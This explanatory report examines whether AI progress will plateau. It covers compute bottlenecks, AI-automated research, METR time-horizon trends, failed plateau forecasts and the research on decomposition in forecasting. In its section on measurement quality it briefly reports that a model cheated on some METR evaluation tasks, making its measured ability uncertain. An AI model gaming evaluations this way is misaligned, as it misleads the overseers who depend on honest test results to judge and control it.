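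Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. Companies responded by using much more computing per employee, as expected if the two are easy to swap, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

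Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that a useful experiment must be almost as large as a leading model's training run, so that research depends on the number of these experiments rather than the total amount of computing. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a strict bottleneck.

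These estimates lead to very different forecasts. Suppose labour and computing have equal weights and a company gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more computing. Its research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58 and doesn't rise at all if the elasticity is zero.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is better. There are only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but in the other estimate, experiments used 90% of compute that year. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong", because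 their assumption holds the number of large experiments constant.

More recent work hasn't resolved the dispute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that software alone probably can't set off runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the leading training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. It cites estimates that put the returns to research in three fields of AI between 1.2 and 1.9. Any value above one favours runaway progress if computing is no constraint, because growth in research labour can then outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence on substitution inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model but acknowledges that they could limit progress.

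The companies treat computing as scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) calls it "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that in the week after new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models in August, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. This suggests that they had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, though it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

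The findings on scale-dependent algorithms support the low elasticity for inventions whose value appears only in large runs. But researchers can do much of the tuning of known methods on small models and extrapolate the results. A single elasticity probably doesn't capture this difference, so a compute shortage might barely affect routine improvements while delaying an invention as important as the Transformer.

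### One supply of money, chips and power

Even if algorithms needed no large experiments, the parts of AI progress could still slow together because developers pay for them from the same budget. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If investors or customers became less willing to provide this money, developers could cut training runs, experiments, researchers' salaries and purchases of expert data at the same time.

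Revenue also links the parts of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. This loop already operates inside individual companies. It would also amplify a slowdown, because disappointing models would earn less money to spend on the next ones.

Chips and electricity are shared more widely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the size of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so training competes with paying customers for the same machines.

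The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year and the world's total grew 2.5-fold, their combined share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. Their growth would have to slow before then, and the limit would apply to their experiments and customer services as well as to training.

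Scarce computing can also speed up progress in algorithms, because developers have a stronger reason to look for methods that save computing when it is expensive. Expensive silicon similarly encouraged research on solar panels that use less of it. This incentive could weaken the correlation between compute and algorithms, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Forecasting the effect on time horizons

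Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the strongest possible link between compute and algorithms. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. That equation has no term for researchers.

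Under this equation, if experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, and a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens time horizons by a fixed percentage, then the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons, because it slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion as training compute.

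Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the second equation. They used estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two thirds of the weight in research, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers made little difference because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. The result would change if AI systems did the research, since their numbers could grow much faster.

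A test of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the amount of compute differs. On logarithmic axes, time horizons rose almost in a straight line with compute. After an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute, a single slope for both families explained about 95% of the variation. The slope was 0.45, so ten times more compute makes time horizons about 2.8 times longer. The line bent down slightly for the largest models, and many of the horizons were estimated from scores on other tests.

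The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing the growth rate of time horizons by the slope gives the growth rate of effective compute, and subtracting the growth rate of training compute leaves the part due to algorithms. This is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly two- to 37-fold. Unlike the older estimates of about threefold, it includes improvements made after the main training run. Because the interval is so wide, the agreement between the estimates is weak support for either.

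For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which the press had reported in 2025. In these, compute keeps growing at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The consequences grow with the difficulty of the milestone:

- AI systems complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, half the time, in 2033 instead of 2029.
- They complete such tasks 80% of the time seven years later than the old trend suggests.
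- If the slight bend in the line is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 on the old trend would arrive in 2030, while one due in 2034 would arrive in 2040.

The forecast hasn't had a real test, since the predicted slowdown is still more than a year away. It is best read as a calculation of what follows if compute limits every part of AI progress. That assumption rules out AI systems that speed up research without more computing, and such systems are the main reason the forecast could turn out too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic if time horizons respond less and less to compute.

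A compute slowdown would also look milder on some measures than on others. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms. The gap between their models eventually shrinks to zero on any test with a maximum score, but the developer who keeps spending more stays ahead on time horizons, which have no maximum. Frozen budgets would therefore eventually have little effect on scores that have a maximum, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate without the extra spending.

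### AI systems doing AI research

AI might allow algorithms to keep improving without growth in compute. If AI systems can do much of the research, the supply of research labour can grow even when the numbers of staff and chips don't.

OpenAI's November 2026 figures show rapid progress on small pieces of research. In October, its agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI still described people as central to the work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on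 core software*.

These percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to hand to an agent, probably ones they thought it could do, so they don't measure how much faster research goes. Even if agents instantly finished 46% of all research work, the other 54% would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.9 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with the work left to people in place of the part of a program that can't be split up. OpenAI similarly said in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

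The September report also found that researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents. Planning what to research remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

Agents look much more capable on benchmarks than in these company records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside companies with the length implied by general ability scores and METR's time horizons. The implied length was 33 times longer than the one at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. Part of the gap exists because test tasks are tidier than real ones, but forecasting how much AI speeds up research requires results from real work.

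*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is more directly relevant to the dispute about experiments. It tested AI models on eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the best text for training a small model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for all of them. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

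The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with about 1/2.3 of the computing, a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage may be small. An average run with the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

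This is direct evidence that better judgment can replace some computing. A model that picks its experiments well gets the same result from fewer chip-hours, as the higher of Whitfill and Wu's elasticities implies. A factor of 2.3 is less than a year of growth in OpenAI's compute spending. But if the recent trend continued for another year, it would add another factor of 16, more than any developer's yearly growth in compute.

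There are several reasons to doubt that the trend carries over to the leading developers' research:

- The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and didn't speed up. Scores probably rise slowly late in a run, so a small lead in skill can save a lot of computing without leading to a much better result.
- Every problem came with a quick and accurate measure of success. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.
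- The experiments ran one after another on a single chip, whereas developers run large experiments in parallel. Nothing in the test shows whether a model can predict what will happen in a run thousands of times larger.
- The models didn't choose the problems, and none of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this may reflect the kind of problem more than a weakness of AI.

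*rTaste* (2026), a separate study of how models propose small experiments, found that most of the proposals were sound but few opened a new line of research. AI systems currently seem much better at improving known methods than at finding the next breakthrough that depends on scale.

If AI helps with only some algorithms, progress may speed up only temporarily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two processes whose computing requirements add together. If AI improves only one, the other becomes the bottleneck. The paper predicts the largest boosts where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models faster to run, and smaller boosts for new model designs. Some gains are also limited because, for example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

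The same paper calculates that AI could keep accelerating its own progress, with no growth in staff or computing, only if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reported gains suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this figure leaves out better choices of experiments, which in their test made each chip-hour about 15% more productive per point. When they include this effect, they find that progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range, but only if AI ran the entire laboratory.

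The result is much weaker if people still do some of the research. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the more optimistic half of the range, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably take more than 30% at OpenAI, since they used 90% of its research compute in 2024.

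AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. A shortage of computing power would slow the growth of this agent workforce, although efficiency gains would partly make up for it. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the same chips could run 2.5 times as many agents each year. But those chips couldn't run more experiments at the scale of the largest models unless developers also shrank the models, because a more efficient algorithm doesn't by itself make those experiments smaller.

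## How have past predictions of an AI plateau fared?

Since 2022, forecasters have predicted that AI progress would slow because of the cost of computing, a shortage of training text, shrinking returns from larger training runs, or the end of quick gains in reasoning. At least one of these sources of progress stalled for a while. Overall ability kept rising, though sometimes more slowly than optimists expected.

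### The cost of computing (2022)

In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) forecast that the growth of training compute would soon slow, and thought the slowdown might already have begun. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012. CSET argued that such growth couldn't last because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between the many processors training them.

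Whether the forecast came true depends on which growth rate is used. In 2018 OpenAI researchers estimated that the compute of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. That pace ended, as it had to. By common estimates, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $5 million, and tenfold yearly growth in spending would have pushed that figure past US GDP within seven years. But 600,000-fold growth over eight years is about 5.3-fold a year, and the compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. CSET was almost certain that developers couldn't maintain the previous decade's growth, but by this measure they have nearly maintained it for six more years.

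Epoch AI's projection from the same year was also too low. It estimated that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Training Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, about six times the central estimate. Epoch AI had called its numbers projections rather than predictions, and had assumed a slowdown beginning gradually in 2022.

Splitting compute into spending and hardware price-performance would have improved both forecasts. Epoch AI used the falling cost of computing to guess when the fast trend would end, but it did not forecast spending. A forecaster in 2022 could have estimated how much further spending could grow. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, fivefold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow about 3.5-fold a year. Starting from $5 million in 2020, the cost of a single run would reach $300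 billion, roughly 1% of the American economy, around 2029, so the limit that CSET described was real but most of a decade away.

CSET also expected that better algorithms and chips would make up for only part of the lost growth, and that researchers would turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The first expectation hasn't been tested, because compute kept growing. As for the second, the leading developers mostly kept building larger general-purpose models.

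### Running out of text (2022)

Also in 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much text people have written and compared it with the growing amounts used to train language models. In *Will we run out of data?* they concluded that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

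The forecast was that progress might slow unless models learned more from the same data or developers found new sources, and both happened. In 2024 the same group revised its estimate of when developers would run out of public human text to between 2026 and 2032. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as curated collections, and models could learn from the same text several times. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion a year later. Developers have since added synthetic text and practice environments for reinforcement learning, neither of which counts as human writing.

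Outsiders don't know how close the leading companies are to using up human text, so that part of the forecast may still turn out right. But if a shortage of good text had been holding back the main training run, base models should have been especially hard to improve in 2026. OpenAI's base models improved much faster that year than in the previous four years. This evidence is limited, because OpenAI measured the improvement on computer code, and its models may have improved only because they learned from more code.

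Treating data as a separate part helped developers see what they would have to replace. But it gave a poor date for a plateau because it assumed a fixed stock of one material. Hsieh and colleagues made a similar mistake about batteries by assuming that manufacturers would stay with one type of cathode.

### Smaller gains from larger training runs (2024)

In November 2024 Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that leading developers were gaining less than they had hoped from larger main training runs. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up main training had levelled off. OpenAI released its big new model, which staff called Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

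Outsiders had little hard evidence until *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. In the main training run, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 61%, and a loss of 0.4 to 67%. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

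*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. The first rate raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% a year, and the second by about 17%. On the fitted lines, the loss fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the four years before.

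The reports of 2024 were therefore largely right about OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A larger training run still produced a better base model, but OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller one.

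Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same chart, that the main training run had kept producing gains and had only become less exciting than reinforcement learning. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which could settle much of the disagreement. Returns had fallen if OpenAI used far more compute and gained little, but they had not really been tested if it used only a little more.

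gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, favours the second explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to enlarge its main training runs for two years, then combined two years of research in a model finished around March 2026 and quickly put its unused computing capacity to work. The steep fall in loss would then be mostly catching up, and forecasters shouldn't expect it to continue at that rate.

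The flat stretch may also be partly an illusion. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but losses are hard to compare between companies because their tokens and test data differ.

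Overall ability rose faster than before, even while OpenAI's base models barely improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizons and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Much of the speedup came from reasoning models.

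Tracking the main training run and later training separately would have helped a forecaster here. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months before the reports appeared. The forecaster could have seen that progress from the main run was slow and that progress from later training had barely begun. The split would not have shown how large the gains from reasoning would be.

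The same split can also produce a forecast of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A developer can increase the computing used for reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing while reinforcement learning's share is small, but not once that share is large. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

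The relation between the base model and overall ability is still unclear. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, two general indices of ability, Epoch AI's and the MCI that METR uses, stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A better base model might then add less to a test score if it gains less from writing longer answers. Alternatively, the gains from reinforcement learning may have shrunk while the base models improved, so that one component again took over from another. The public data can't confirm either explanation.

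### S-curves fitted to time horizons (2026)

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published the most explicit prediction of a plateau based on component technologies. They fitted their models to METR's results for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. With a single S-curve, they estimated a midpoint of June 2025. With a two-part model, they estimated midpoints of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

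The single S-curve had the smallest error, 27 on their scale, against 340 for METR's exponential and 204 for the two-part model. They warned that these numbers aren't strictly comparable, because they estimated the models in different ways and tested each on the data used to fit it. The scale also favours their S-curve because they fitted it by minimising squared errors in task length. A half-hour miss then counts the same for a three-hour horizon as for a 30-minute one, so the few longest horizons largely determine the curve. METR fits the logarithm of task length, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

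Another reason not to fit an S-curve, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that small differences in early data can lead to wildly different ceilings.

The single S-curve levels off at a time horizon of roughly 4 hours. METR measured a time horizon of about 1.8 hours for o3, released in April 2025, and 2.3 hours for GPT-5, released in August. A curve that fits these results reaches about 2 hours at its midpoint in June, and an S-curve's midpoint is half its ceiling.

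| Model | METR's result appeared | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR has changed its tests over this period, so the differences between the results are approximate, but a working week is about ten times the ceiling. Before the paper came out, METR had published a result above the ceiling for Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models.

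The two-part model allowed more growth, since it stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's result gives a time horizon of about 7 hours by then. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February, though the 95% interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

OpenAI's loss data support the paper's account of the past, in which basic ability levelled off and reasoning kept the trend going. But the paper modelled basic ability as an S-curve past its midpoint, where growth can only slow down, and OpenAI's base models began improving about seven times faster around February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The comparison isn't exact, because Ge and colleagues count some of the later training as part of basic ability. They acknowledged that their forecast assumed no new breakthrough, and left it to others to judge how likely one was.

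A plain extrapolation of the whole trend did better than the single S-curve. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours, and that the rest was an allowance for recent faster growth. By March the forecast already looked too low. The November result is close to the 80th percentile, so the central forecast was off by a factor of less than two, and the single S-curve by a factor of about ten.

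In this case, splitting progress into parts explained past progress but made the forecast worse. Ge and colleagues could only include the parts they knew about, and they assumed that a part that had slowed would not speed up again.

### How good are the new measurements?

METR's figures for the newest models are much less certain than those for older ones. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. It also reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

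The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. An error that large could narrow the gap between the S-curve's ceiling and the latest result, but not close it.

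The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models took well over a year to make the first increase and about a year to make the second. If Fithian is right, the underlying improvement sped up by more than the time horizons suggest.

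Two benchmarks that don't use METR's tasks also showed large gains. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup that November.

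These gains are hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in mid-2025 or mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about whether growth is exponential, because both scores are percentages and will flatten eventually.

### Forecasts of growth that missed

Forecasts of rapid growth have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, made dated predictions about AI progress leading to superhuman systems in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, before counting any help from AI systems with the research.

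Results from inside companies are further below the forecasts. Naam estimated from general ability scores that the best models of September 2026 should complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's central estimate from its own records is that its agents complete tasks of about 12 minutes at that rate, so Naam's figure is 133 times as high. The length of task OpenAI's agents complete at that rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend had implied.

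METR's November update points to a similar weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so its gains may not carry over to work like this. An AI user whose job depends on judgment could reasonably say that progress in 2026 was slower than the time horizons show.

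People who expect a plateau can fairly reply that every part has a limit. Spending can't outgrow the economy, and the supply of human-written text is finite. OpenAI's base models stalled for more than two years. Ge and colleagues add that extrapolating METR's trend means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, which nobody can guarantee.

The failure of earlier predictions is only weak evidence against this argument. If a trend ends only once, every prediction of its end before the last, correct one will have been wrong. The four cases also overlap, since they concern the same few companies over the same few years.

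Forecasters can use a limit to date a slowdown only if they can measure how far away it is. They can do this for spending, and the calculation for training runs suggests a limit around 2029. They can also do it for the stock of human text, but developers found substitutes. Nobody has found a way to measure how much further reinforcement learning can go, and Ge and colleagues based their midpoint for reasoning on the shape of a curve rather than on any known limit.

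### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has repeatedly changed its forecasts as new evidence came in. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group was looking for alternatives to basing its model on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to replacing programmers, and that they preferred to estimate how much faster AI makes programmers work and extrapolate that.

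The largest change came in November, after METR studied Anthropic's internal records. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 80% of one doubling is about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%.

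They then forecast when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in AI systems' skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
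- Keeping only those runs of the project's model that match the 1.7-fold speedup gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speedup, 1.2-fold, in May 2026.

Everyone who wrote the update now expects this milestone to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give AI a 35–65% chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

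The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. METR's findings about Anthropic influenced the forecast more than any other source, and outsiders can't check most of the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz adds that evidence from public models alone could support a different account, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise didn't change.

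The project's model already included AI automating research and thereby speeding up progress, but it still gave the acceleration a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues varied the model's parameters and structure to find out why, but reached no firm conclusion.

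## How should a forecaster test a claim that AI is about to plateau?

Someone who expects a plateau because one source of progress is running out is forecasting by parts. This method has a mixed record on AI. Splitting training compute into spending and hardware would have improved the forecasts of 2022. But when Ge and colleagues split ability into a basic model and reasoning, they expected a slowdown that hadn't arrived by the date they gave. Researchers in other fields have tested forecasting by parts since the 1970s, and their results suggest when it is worth the effort.

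### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Early tests of decomposition used estimates of everyday statistics. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) split 151 people into two groups. One group directly estimated figures such as the number of packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, while the other answered the same questions broken into smaller ones. The second group made better estimates, especially on subjects they knew little about.

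In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that the method can also make estimates less accurate. They asked 280 people ten such questions and measured by what factor the answers were too high or too low. The table shows six of the questions.

| Quantity | True value | Average error of a direct guess | Average error of an estimate by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 24.1 million | 93-fold | 1.9-fold |
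| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34-fold | 1.7-fold |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8-fold | 11-fold |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9-fold | 47-fold |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. The paper's figure of about a 20-fold gain on the large quantities comes from subtracting one error from the other. Dividing one by the other gives a typical gain of about fourfold.

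The method works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, as they were for the wheat harvest. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, their guesses about each part varied as widely as their guesses about the total, and multiplying the parts compounded the errors. Errors in the same direction are especially harmful. If a forecaster overestimates two factors by 20% each, the product is 44% too high.

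AI forecasters usually have a past trend to extend, so tests on time series are more relevant to them. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) studied 12 yearly series, including road accidents and sales of personal computers, in which some forces push the total up and others push it down. Road accidents, for example, rise with more driving and fall with safer cars. They made 800 forecasts, up to ten years ahead. Splitting a series into parts and forecasting each one cut the typical error by more than half in the nine series that wholly or partly met two conditions: the forces on each part pointed one way, and each part was fairly predictable. It made little difference in the other three.

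*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) reports a review of 16 earlier studies of forecasting by parts, all of which found better accuracy. The average error fell by 35% in the eight that measured the gain. This record is suspiciously good, since splitting made several estimates worse in the 1994 experiment. Scott Armstrong co-wrote the review and every study described so far, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests.

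*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on AI forecasters. An AI agent broke each of 500 questions about events in late 2025 into three to five smaller ones. Another model researched and answered those, and a third made the final forecast. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small, and the 95% intervals overlap. Part of it may come from the extra research done for the smaller questions, some of it two days later.

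### Experts and trend lines

Claims that AI is about to plateau often rest on expert judgment. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked how accurate expert judgment had been for six energy technologies. They compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts from four models that extrapolated past trends in cost, either over time or with cumulative production.

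The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, adds that the researchers didn't take this as proof that models beat experts in general, because they had few technologies to compare and the forecasts covered at most ten years.

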